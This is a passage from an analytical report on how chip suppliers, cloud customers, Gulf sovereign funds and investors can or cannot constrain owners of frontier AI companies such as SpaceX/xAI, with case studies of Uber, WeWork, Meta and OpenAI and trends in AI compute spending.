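Anthropic has more suppliers than SpaceX has customers of this size. In September, Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, at most a sixth of it with SpaceX and the rest with suppliers including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But during a shortage, Anthropic could not replace hundreds of thousands of chips in 90 days without cutting back research or service to users. For now, either company would hurt itself by leaving the arrangement. The balance would shift toward Anthropic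 if computing became plentiful and toward SpaceX if it became scarcer.

From early 2027, Musk can also end the deal for any reason, leaving Anthropic, a competitor, 90 days to find other computing. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computing back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

### Power to delay and power to shape

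The table applies the three conditions for dependence to SpaceX's main suppliers and customers.

| Party | SpaceX's need | Freedom to refuse | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Essential for the next clusters | Until it delivers the chips | Google's or AMD's chips, after a delay |
| TSMC | Essential, mostly through Nvidia | Until it delivers to Nvidia | Samsung or Intel, with less proven factories |
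| Memory makers | Essential | Until they deliver | Three firms, all in high demand |
| Power suppliers | Essential every day | Limited for a public utility | Grid, gas or batteries |
| Anthropic | Pays for much of the expansion | From early 2027 | Other renters, while the shortage lasts |
| Google | Smaller, but large | From 2027 | Other renters, while the shortage lasts |

Nvidia meets all three conditions for a new cluster. If it moved SpaceX to the back of the queue, Musk might lose many months and could lose customers too. Google could have cancelled its contract if SpaceX had not provided the Nvidia chips by 30 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Nvidia has less power once SpaceX has installed a chip. It can withhold repairs and software updates, but it can't easily stop SpaceX from training a model on the chip.

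Anthropic's power lasts longer because it pays every month. If Anthropic left, SpaceX might have to postpone its next cluster, but would also get back a large amount of computing, which Musk could use to train Grok. A customer that left in protest at a dangerous model could therefore slow the owner's expansion while giving him more chips for that model. If the customer stays, SpaceX has less computing for its own models now, but the customer's payments fund more later.

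Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety, so it is more likely than most customers to care about how other companies use AI. Yet the terms that Anthropic and SpaceX have disclosed cover only capacity, price and notice. SpaceX did not file the agreements themselves, so they could contain conditions on use that outsiders have not seen.

Nvidia could demand safety tests before it sold chips to anyone. A buyer who refused might turn to Google or AMD, and antitrust officials might suspect Nvidia of using safety as an excuse to favor some customers. Nvidia would also lose sales, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Governments can solve this problem by making every supplier apply the same rule, but then the government decides how to limit the use of chips, rather than the supplier. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to limit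 their military use, and Nvidia has had to comply, losing billions of dollars in sales.

Companies that rent their computing are more exposed to pressure from suppliers. Cloud contracts often ban certain uses, and the cloud company can cut off customers that break the rules because it controls the machines. No cloud company can do this to an owner like Musk, who has his own cluster, even if he depends on Nvidia to build it and on Anthropic to help pay for it.

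## Do sovereign wealth funds gain a say over the AI they pay for?

Sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, do not appear to have gained any say over how Elon Musk's companies train or use AI. Several Gulf states have put money into X, xAI or SpaceX, but their shares carry very few votes, and American law discourages them from asking for anything more. Their control of land, electricity and permits may give them more influence than their shares do.

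### What the Gulf funds own

The older entries in the table come from Musk's 2022 disclosures and company announcements. Semafor's *Gulf’s SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026) gave the figures for Humain and Kingdom Holding's SpaceX stake. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026) reported the orders for SpaceX's public offering, citing unnamed sources.

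| Investor | Investments | Known sums |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar Investment Authority | Twitter in 2022, xAI's Series C and E | $375 million in Twitter |
| Kingdom Holding and its founder, Prince Alwaleed | Twitter in 2022, xAI's Series B and C | About $1.9 billion of Twitter shares; Kingdom's SpaceX stake worth $4.5 billion in March 2026 |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | xAI's Series C and E | None |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI's Series C | None |
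| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI's Series E | $3 billion |
| Public Investment Fund, or PIF (Saudi Arabia) | SpaceX's public offering | Ordered $1–5 billion |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | SpaceX's public offering | Ordered $1–5 billion |

Bloomberg's sources also expected a large order from Qatar. The funds may have received fewer shares than they ordered, as often happens in a popular offering. Kingdom Holding is not a state fund, but PIF has owned about 17% of it since 2022. Humain is an AI company that PIF set up in 2025.

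The stakes in X and xAI have all become SpaceX shares, almost certainly Class A shares with one vote each. At the Series E price, Humain's $3 billion became about 28.5 million SpaceX shares, which were worth $3.8 billion at the offering price but carry 0.04% of the votes. If PIF, Kuwait and Qatar each bought $5 billion of shares in the offering, they would have about 0.3% of the votes together with Humain and Kingdom Holding, compared with Musk's 82%. The undisclosed stakes could make the Gulf total several times larger, but that would not change the outcome of any vote.

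No state investor appears to have had a seat on the board of xAI or SpaceX. The clearest sign of a special right comes from press reports in 2022 that anyone who invested at least $250 million in Twitter would get confidential information that smaller investors would not. Qatar had invested enough to qualify, but it is unclear whether that right survived the mergers. SpaceX also has an agreement that lets some investors make it register their shares for public sale, but that only makes it easier for them to sell.

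### Why the stakes are passive

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. The president can block an investment or force the investor to sell. CFIUS once dealt mainly with deals that gave a foreigner control of an American company. A 2018 law extended its reach to smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data, if the investor also gets any of the following:

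- access to technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to either
- a part in important decisions about the technology or data, beyond voting its shares.

A fund that gets none of these can usually buy a small stake without a review. Suppose a Gulf fund wants 3% of Harbour AI, the hypothetical company from earlier sections. If it also asks to test each model before release, the testing would give it technical information and a part in decisions, so the investment may need a review that takes months and could end in refusal. If it drops the request, Harbour gets the money sooner. The law therefore discourages a state fund from seeking a check on how Harbour's models are used, though the fund can still refuse to invest.

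A formally passive stake can still come with access. ProPublica obtained court records about Tomales Bay Capital, an American firm that bought SpaceX shares and sold pieces of its funds to investors, including some with addresses in China and Russia. The firm's lawyer said these investors were passive and received only financial information about the funds. But in a 2021 pitch to a potential Chinese investor, the firm's head had promised quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits, and interviews with its finance chief. The records also show $48 million from funds linked to Bracket Capital, a firm that manages money for Qatar's royal family, but they don't show whether this money was the family's.

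Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a professor who has reviewed foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that the American government would mainly want to know whether such investors learned anything confidential about SpaceX's technology or plans. SpaceX also has reason to be careful because it builds spy satellites for the Pentagon. It barred mainland Chinese and Hong Kong investors from its public offering.

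### What a state can offer besides money

A state can provide a site, connect it to the grid and approve it quickly. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) compares two loans that Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund signed with Humain in November 2026. One provides up to $293 million for chips that draw about 25 megawatts. The other provides up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve a gigawatt. The second loan is about 1% of what a one-gigawatt cluster costs, but the cluster would be useless without the connection.

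In the United States, SpaceX needs such approvals from several bodies. It plans to spend more than $74 billion on a six-gigawatt site in Arizona and another site in Texas. *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses* (Sean, 2026) reported that the plans still needed a county permit, a power contract and a local tax vote, and that both sites faced public votes on 9 December. A monarchy can settle such questions without a public vote, which is attractive to an owner who wants to build quickly.

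States can also offer access to their markets. SpaceX told investors that it needs each country's approval to offer its satellite service for phones. In May 2025, Musk thanked Saudi Arabia for allowing Starlink on ships and aircraft. *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he was in Riyadh that day with President Trump and several other technology executives. Since the merger, a government that objects to something Grok does could threaten Starlink's license, even if it owns no SpaceX shares.

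### The planned data center in Saudi Arabia

Musk announced in November 2025 that xAI and Humain would develop a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia with Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that he spoke at an investment forum in Washington, shortly before Trump and the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. The crown prince founded Humain, which, according to Fortune (2025), aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034.

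The agreement also covered a national network of computing sites and the use of Grok throughout the country, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Humain planned to build Grok into software it sells to government and business. Within months, it invested $3 billion in xAI.

At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the data center would cost about $19 billion. It would also draw more than 467 megawatts, the total capacity of Saudi Arabia's data centers in early 2026 according to *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026).

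The United States could stop the project by blocking export of the chips. Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia* cited a New York Times report that doubts about Saudi access to American chips had delayed the agreement. Around the time of Musk's announcement, the Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, on condition that it met security and reporting rules. If each chip used as much power as those at Colossus 2, these would draw about 80 megawatts, a sixth of the site's planned capacity.

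A year later, neither company appeared to have announced the start of construction or a cancellation. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) still listed xAI as a partner of Humain in September, but Humain was building for others. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that Humain had started work on the first 100 megawatts of a campus on the Red Sea coast. In October, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that the cloud company Nebius was Humain's first customer at Neom, the development that includes this part of the coast. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) mentioned another 50 megawatts for an American customer that Humain did not name. Even if that customer is SpaceX, 50 megawatts is only a tenth of the original plan.

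War has made the Gulf a riskier place for computing clusters. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it.

If SpaceX and Humain do build the site, the Saudi government could cut off its electricity or seize its chips, which no shareholder could do. But SpaceX already had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity by mid-2026, so Musk could keep training models in Memphis. The government might have more influence as a customer. For example, it could refuse to use Grok unless xAI made it avoid criticizing the royal family. This would be a real check on how Grok is used, though there is no public evidence that the Saudi government has made such a demand.

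The chip rules give Gulf states a reason to please American companies too. Hancock reported that G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, had held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Experts linked the talks to G42's need for advanced chips after 2027, when its permission to buy them without a license runs out. Saudi Arabia did not yet have even that temporary permission. A state-backed company that may give up control to get chips has little power to dictate to the Americans who can help it get them.

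### Influence without votes

In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a leaked internal message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes him as estimating that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and as saying that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. Amodei wanted the investments to be "purely financial", so that the investors would gain no leverage.

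He doubted that this would fully work. An investor who might also join later rounds could gain "some soft power", he wrote, because the company would find it harder to refuse what that investor wanted. He also worried that the largest investments might come only with other concessions.

Suppose a fund supplies $3 billion of the $20 billion that Harbour raises this year, and Harbour expects to need as much again next year. The founder considers publishing research that would embarrass the fund's government, then decides against it. The fund has influenced Harbour without voting or even complaining, so there would be almost no evidence of its influence. Resource dependence theory would predict this, since the fund can still decide whether to invest next year.

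Amodei's message shows that the head of a frontier AI company expected this pressure, which is weaker evidence than a case of someone giving in to it. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024 and he was defending a change of policy, so he had a reason to stress how badly the company needed the investment. Anthropic later took money from the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX, and there is little public sign that either fund changed how the company trains or releases its models.

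Musk was more exposed to this kind of influence before xAI joined SpaceX. Humain supplied about 15% of xAI's Series E, and two other Gulf funds were among the main investors. $3 billion covers about a week of the capital spending SpaceX planned for late 2026, and its public offering had many other buyers. The Saudi state has also been limiting its spending. According to an adviser quoted by Hancock, PIF wants the companies it owns to rely less on state money, and Humain is now looking for outside investors.

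### Perhaps the funds only want returns and goodwill

A simpler explanation for the Gulf funds' behavior is that they wanted to make money and stay on good terms with Musk and Washington. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority also invest in xAI's competitors, so they have little reason to push one company toward a particular use of AI. The governments that own the funds compete with each other for data centers and chips, so the funds are unlikely to pressure Musk together.

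Humain's demands mostly fit this explanation. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said "We don't do passive investments" when describing a planned venture fund of at least $10 billion, according to Hancock. The fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the kingdom. These terms affect where a company computes and hires but leave it free to decide what to train.

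The wish to keep a government's goodwill can still affect an owner's decisions. An owner who wants a site, a Starlink license and an investment from the same government has three reasons not to offend it. But the demands that have become public are about business, and Musk could probably do without any one of these states. The evidence therefore favors the simpler explanation, although it cannot rule out quiet influence.

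### Would control by an unelected government be better than none?

If a Gulf state could stop Musk from releasing a model, people who worry mainly about one person acting alone might welcome that, because he would need someone else's agreement before doing anything irreversible. Even an undemocratic government could object to AI that might kill its people or help overthrow it. If several rival states each had to agree, no single government could approve a dangerous release by itself.

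Others would see a new danger, because the Saudi and Emirati governments do not answer to voters at home, and people in other countries have even less influence over them. These governments could use their power over Musk to obtain surveillance tools or silence critics. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted Amodei's message with his earlier view that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI, partly so that authoritarian states could not overpower them. State money could also weaken other checks, since an owner who can turn to a friendly monarchy has less need to satisfy lenders or public shareholders.

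A state that can only block a release can at worst keep a useful model from the public, but if it can demand changes to the model or a copy of it, two unaccountable parties can misuse the AI instead of one. These powers are hard to separate because a state that can block a release can offer its consent in exchange for a copy. A state's veto would therefore be an improvement only if something prevented that trade, such as a public contract that an independent court could enforce.

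## When have funders made the head of a technology company change course?

Funders have removed the head of a technology company when they could gather enough votes or when the company was about to run out of money. They pushed Travis Kalanick out of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017 and Adam Neumann out of the office-rental company WeWork in 2019. At Meta in 2022 they got spending cuts that mostly didn't last, and at OpenAI in 2023 they helped the chief executive defeat his own board.

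### Uber and Travis Kalanick, 2017

Kalanick had about 10% of Uber's stock and 16% of its votes, according to the *Verified Complaint* (2017) that the venture capital firm Benchmark filed when it sued him. Benchmark had 13% of the stock and 20% of the votes. Neither had a majority, so each needed allies.

Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive on 20 June 2017, the day two venture capitalists handed him a letter at a Chicago hotel. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces the letter in full. It came from five firms that together held about 40% of the votes, including Benchmark and the fund manager Fidelity. The firms wanted him to resign immediately and permanently, give independent directors two of the three board seats he controlled, support a board-led search for his successor, and hire an experienced finance chief.

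Apart from the one about the finance chief, these demands had little to do with money. The investors were reacting to reports of sexual harassment and discrimination at Uber, and to a lawsuit alleging that Uber had obtained trade secrets from Waymo, Google's self-driving car business. They argued that Uber's reputation would keep getting worse and that this would hurt everyone with a stake in the company. Funders can therefore object to how a company behaves as well as to what it spends, at least when its behavior threatens their investment.

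The investors could also threaten Kalanick. Benchmark said his written promises about the board seats had kept it from suing him for fraud and from joining other large shareholders in a public campaign to remove him. It sued him in August, accusing him of breaking those promises. He had taken one of the three seats himself and could still fill the other two.

An investment by the Japanese technology group SoftBank settled the fight. In October, Uber's board voted unanimously to give every share one vote, which would cut Kalanick's voting power from 16% to 11%, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Searches For Harmony*. Benchmark would lose its extra votes too. The change depended on the investment from SoftBank, which had threatened to back Uber's rival Lyft instead, Fortune (2017) reported. The deal closed in January 2018 and gave SoftBank two seats on the board.

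Uber did not need SoftBank's money urgently. Fox Business' *Uber racks up rides, losses amid setbacks* put Uber's cash at $6.6 billion in June 2017, down from about $7.2 billion in March. At that rate the cash would have lasted almost three years. But SoftBank was also offering to buy shares from Uber's early investors, and Benchmark's stake was worth nearly $9 billion. Some of the people who could approve the new voting rules therefore stood to gain from the deal.

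### WeWork and Adam Neumann, 2019

Neumann had a majority of WeWork's votes, so his investors could not outvote him. His shares originally carried 20 votes each. The one-eleventh threshold from the Harbour example becomes 1 / (*k* + 1) when a founder's shares carry *k* votes each.

| Votes per founder share | Stake needed for a majority |
|---|---|
| 20 | More than 4.8% |
| 10 | More than 9.1% |
| 3 | More than 25% |

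WeWork planned to sell shares to the public in September 2019, but investors disliked both its losses and Neumann's power. He first agreed to cut his votes from 20 to 10 per share, which still left him with a majority. WeWork also promised to let its board remove him as chief executive, according to Axios' *WeWork reins in CEO to save IPO* (2019). Neither concession attracted enough buyers. By September, WeWork was considering a valuation as low as $10 billion, down from the $47 billion at which SoftBank had invested in January.

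After WeWork postponed the offering, SoftBank rallied other directors against Neumann. He resigned as chief executive on 24 September and accepted a cut to three votes per share, which ended his voting majority, according to The National's *WeWork CEO steps down and cedes control after investor revolt*. If only he held shares with extra votes, he must have owned between 9% and 25% of the company.

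WeWork needed money soon. It had $2.5 billion in cash at the end of June, but CBS News' *WeWork CEO Adam Neumann ousted as company runs low on cash* calculated that this would last only about five months. WeWork was using up roughly $250 million a month, had pledged $535 million to property investors, and had promised its bondholders to keep at least $1.1 billion in cash from 2020. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that banks were arranging a $6 billion credit line, which WeWork could use only if it raised at least $3 billion in a public offering by the end of the year. Postponing the offering therefore put at least $9 billion at risk.

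In October, WeWork announced a rescue by SoftBank that included $5 billion of new financing, $1.5 billion that SoftBank had already promised for the following April, and an offer to buy up to $3 billion of existing shares. In return, the board received voting control over the remaining shares of WeWork's founder, Neumann. SoftBank would own about 80% of WeWork but not a majority of its votes. Fortune (2019) cited a report that SoftBank had also offered Neumann $200 million to support the deal, surrender much of his voting stake and leave the board.

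Neumann had some bargaining power because SoftBank had already invested so much and wanted a successful offering to help it raise money for its second investment fund. Walking away would have hurt SoftBank as well as WeWork, so SoftBank put in more money and replaced Neumann. The change did not save WeWork, which filed for bankruptcy four years later.

### Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, 2022

Zuckerberg had a majority of Meta's votes in 2022, and Meta had about $42 billion of cash and securities that autumn. Its other shareholders could do little to influence him except sell their shares.

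By October, Meta's share price had fallen about 63% that year. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter, published a letter asking Meta to cut staff costs by 20%, reduce its roughly $30 billion of yearly capital spending by at least $5 billion, and limit spending on the metaverse to $5 billion a year, according to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*. Meta's Reality Labs division was building the metaverse, Zuckerberg's plan for shared virtual worlds.

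Two days later Meta forecast that its capital spending and Reality Labs' losses would grow in 2023. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. In November it announced 11,000 job cuts, and in March 2023 another 10,000. It also lowered its forecast for capital spending. The table compares Gerstner's demands with what happened. The 2022 staff figure is from June, and the others are from the end of the year.

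| Gerstner's demand | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by 20% | 83,553 staff | 67,317 staff | 78,865 staff |
| Cut capital spending by at least $5 billion | $32.0 billion | $28.1 billion | $72.2 billion |
| Spend at most $5 billion a year on the metaverse | $13.7 billion loss | $16.1 billion loss | $19.2 billion loss |

Meta therefore met the staffing demand almost exactly, and its workforce was still 6% smaller at the end of 2025 than in June 2022. It made most of the requested cut in capital spending, but by 2024 it was spending more than before the cut. It never reduced metaverse spending to anywhere near $5 billion. Reality Labs' losses grew every year. Meta (2026) reported that the division had $2.2 billion of revenue in 2025, which, added to its loss, implies that it spent about $21 billion. Some of that went to smart glasses, which are not really part of the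 metaverse.

A falling share price can hurt even a company that doesn't need to sell shares, because technology companies pay their staff partly in stock. After a 63% fall, Meta would have had to issue 2.7 times as many shares to give its employees the same value. But the share price probably wasn't the only cause of the cuts, since Meta's advertising revenue was shrinking and other large technology companies were laying off staff too.

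Zuckerberg shifted money away from Reality Labs in 2026, four years after Gerstner's letter, because he wanted to spend it on AI. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that Meta expected capital spending of $135–145 billion for the year, about five times its 2023 level. In the third quarter, Meta's spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $2.1 billion, yet its shares rose more than 5% after the results.

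The restraint on Meta's capital spending therefore lasted about a year. This may be partly because many investors who disliked the metaverse seem to think AI will make money, so the spending in 2026 doesn't mean that Zuckerberg ignored them. If they turned against AI, he might make cuts again, as he did in 2022.

But Meta has since made it easier for Zuckerberg to raise money without giving up votes. He has 60.6% of the votes with 13.4% of the stock, and Meta could have sold about $700 billion of new shares before he lost his majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). In October 2026 the company announced a new class of nonvoting shares, so that even larger sales would not threaten his control. The independent directors who negotiated the plan with him discussed resigning at one point. *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg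 fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) notes that Meta can also use the shares to buy companies and recruit AI researchers. Meta's growing need for outside money has thus led it to protect its founder's control, though a Delaware court has yet to rule on the change.

### OpenAI and Sam Altman, 2023

At OpenAI, funders strengthened the person in charge. Altman, the chief executive, owned no shares and had one of six votes on the board. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and was supposed to put its mission of safe and beneficial AI ahead of investors' profits. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

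Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of Altman's firing only minutes before the public did. It still had leverage because OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and much of the investment consisted of computing that Microsoft had not yet provided. Other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and that sale might have collapsed without Altman.

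OpenAI's investors pressed the board to reinstate Sam Altman after it dismissed him, and Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, which also contributed to his return, and Microsoft's offer made that threat much more credible. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat.

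OpenAI's funders therefore helped defeat the only body that could legally dismiss its chief executive. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. The funders still showed future directors how hard it would be to dismiss him over a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's conditional funding, 2025

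In March 2025 OpenAI announced that SoftBank would lead an investment of up to $40 billion. SoftBank disclosed that the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its legal form by the end of the year. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the change took more than two years.

OpenAI's old structure capped the profits of many investors. The company first proposed that the nonprofit give up control, but in May 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed the restructuring in October. Investors got ordinary shares without profit caps, and the nonprofit kept about 26% of the new company and the right to choose its directors. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment.

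The OpenAI case is good evidence that funders can change how an AI company is governed without any votes. The funders could withhold $20 billion, which OpenAI would have struggled to replace by the deadline. OpenAI already wanted to change its structure, so the condition didn't force the change, but it made delay very expensive. That probably gave OpenAI a reason to compromise with the attorneys general.

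The investors' condition removed limits on their profits. The two attorneys general, who had no money in OpenAI, asked for a check on use. Under the terms they accepted, the nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model. SoftBank could have made its $20 billion depend on such a committee, so conditional funding could in principle protect the public as well as the investor.

### Pressure over how a model is used

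The clearest example of a business partner changing how people use AI models involves Civitai, a much smaller company that runs a website for sharing image-generating models. In 2025 it tightened its rules on sexual content and then banned models that depict real people, citing pressure from payment companies as well as new laws. Payment companies had a lot of power over Civitai because it needed them every day, they could stop serving it at short notice, and few others would replace them. They were also worried about their own legal risks and reputations. A frontier AI company that earns most of its revenue from large business contracts would be less exposed to such pressure.

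xAI announced its Series E on 6 January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexualized images of real people. Over the next ten days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The timing suggests that governments caused the change. Investors may have complained privately too, but many had probably agreed to invest before the scandal began.

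A funder can also weaken oversight it shares with the company. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo disclosed this in 2024, and Microsoft later confirmed it. Microsoft wanted a better search engine quickly, so its funding came with pressure to release sooner.

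Large customers may also ask for fewer limits on use. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, at the risk of losing a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government told federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract because it had billions of dollars in other revenue. A less careful company with that much other revenue could also refuse a customer who asked for more safety testing.

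### Votes, urgency and the funders' aims

The table compares the five main cases.

| Case | Votes of the person in charge | Need for money | What funders wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017 | 16% | Almost three years of cash | A new chief executive and independent directors | Kalanick resigned and later lost his extra votes |
| WeWork, 2019 | A majority | About five months of cash | Neumann's departure | He resigned and gave up his majority |
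| Meta, 2022 | A majority | Not urgent | Fewer staff and less spending | Fewer staff, a brief cut in capital spending, larger metaverse losses |
| OpenAI, 2023 | One of six board votes | Needed Microsoft's computing every day | Altman's return | He returned with a mostly new board |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The nonprofit chose the board | $20 billion due by the end of the year | A new legal form without profit caps | OpenAI changed its form but the nonprofit kept control |

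WeWork and Meta are the most useful cases for judging Elon Musk's position because both founders held a majority of the votes. Neumann could have outvoted his investors, but he would then have controlled a company that was running out of cash. His own fortune was also at risk because it was mostly in WeWork shares, which secured his $500 million credit line. Zuckerberg had enough money to wait, so he could choose which investor demands to accept, and he protected the project he cared about most.

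Musk has a larger majority than Zuckerberg, and SpaceX's other shareholders cannot dismiss him. His position is therefore closer to Zuckerberg's as long as SpaceX can raise money. It would resemble Neumann's if SpaceX ran out of cash and neither investors nor lenders would supply more. Even then, Musk could probably delay new chip orders, whereas much of WeWork's spending was rent it had committed to pay for many years.

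The funders differed more in power than in aims. They wanted to protect or increase the value of their investments, which led Uber's funders to remove Kalanick and OpenAI's to bring back Altman. If an AI company's misconduct drove away customers and staff, its funders might well act as Uber's did. They would have much less reason to act if a dangerous use of AI was profitable or secret.

Five cases can't establish a rule, and they are not a fair sample. Public fights at famous companies attract attention, but cases where a founder quietly gives in to an investor or ignores an investor's complaint usually don't. SoftBank was also a central funder in three of the five, so the cases may partly reflect how one unusually large investor behaves.

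Broader evidence suggests that investors often replace founders at young companies. Noam Wasserman, a business professor, studied 212 American start-ups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years. Most founders who gave up the job did so under pressure. But those companies were small, and many needed their investors' approval for each new round of money. Musk and Zuckerberg are unusual because they kept their votes until their companies were huge, so the average start-up is a poor guide to how founders like them would respond to pressure.

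## Will AI companies keep needing outside money?

Most leading AI companies will probably need outside money until around the end of the decade, because they keep raising their spending as their revenue grows. They need much of that money to keep expanding, so a company that decided its clusters were large enough could stop needing funders much sooner.

### How fast the largest clusters are growing

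Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled about every seven months, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024. The record rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to about 1.1 million in July 2026, at Colossus 2. Epoch had only ten records, and when it varied them within their likely errors, the annual growth factor mostly fell between 2.3 and 5.1.

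Costs have grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the power capacity of the largest AI site had doubled every ten months, which means it grew by a factor of 2.3 each year. The price of AI chips per watt has barely changed, so the cost of the largest site has probably grown at about the same rate.

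These costs are recent. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* put the most expensive cluster of June 2022 at $200 million. Three years later, the most expensive was Colossus 1, with more than $7 billion of hardware. The hardware in Colossus 2 is probably worth about $24 billion, if it makes up the usual two-thirds of the site's cost.

If costs kept growing 2.3 times a year, the largest site of mid-2028 would cost about $190 billion, but the largest site Epoch expects by then would cost about $86 billion. Single sites may be starting to grow more slowly, although companies may enlarge their plans or link several sites into one cluster.

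### The largest technology companies run short of cash

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses produce before investment. Capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

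Capital spending passed operating cash flow slightly earlier, in the second quarter according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), which was still within Epoch's range. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the five companies had $556.9 billion in capital spending in the first nine months of the year, against operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. Spending had never exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011.

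The table gives the third-quarter results of four of the companies and the dates at which Epoch's trends had them running short.

| Company | Operating cash flow minus capital spending, Q3 2026 | Date implied by Epoch's trends |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
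| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Around mid-2026 |

Meta ran short a year ahead of the trend. Alphabet ran short three quarters ahead, since its second quarter was also negative. A $5.2 billion European fine accounts for part of Alphabet's third-quarter gap, but it would have run short even without the fine.

Forecasters also underestimated spending. Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). By late October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

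The five companies covered the gap partly by cutting share buybacks 83%. Alphabet also raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and borrowed $29 billion. The rating agency S&P expects these companies and SpaceX to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

All five companies are profitable, and Meta still had more than $82 billion of cash and securities, as Phillips (2026) noted in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. But companies that had funded themselves for years went back to outside investors because of AI, so financial independence can be temporary.

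### Cheaper computing and better algorithms

According to Epoch, computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year while costs grew about 2.3-fold, which implies that a dollar buys about 40% more computing each year.

Better algorithms reduce the computing a model needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be from five to fourteen months.

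If both trends continue, the cost of training a model of a given ability will fall each year to about a quarter of what it was the year before. A model as capable as the one Harbour AI trained over three months for $2.1 billion would cost about $130 million to train two years later.

Cheaper chips and better methods help companies that are content to stay behind the frontier. Many rich people could afford to train a model that matched the frontier of two years before. A company at the frontier benefits much less, because it has to beat rivals who have the same chips and often learn the same methods.

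### How close are OpenAI and Anthropic to paying their own way?

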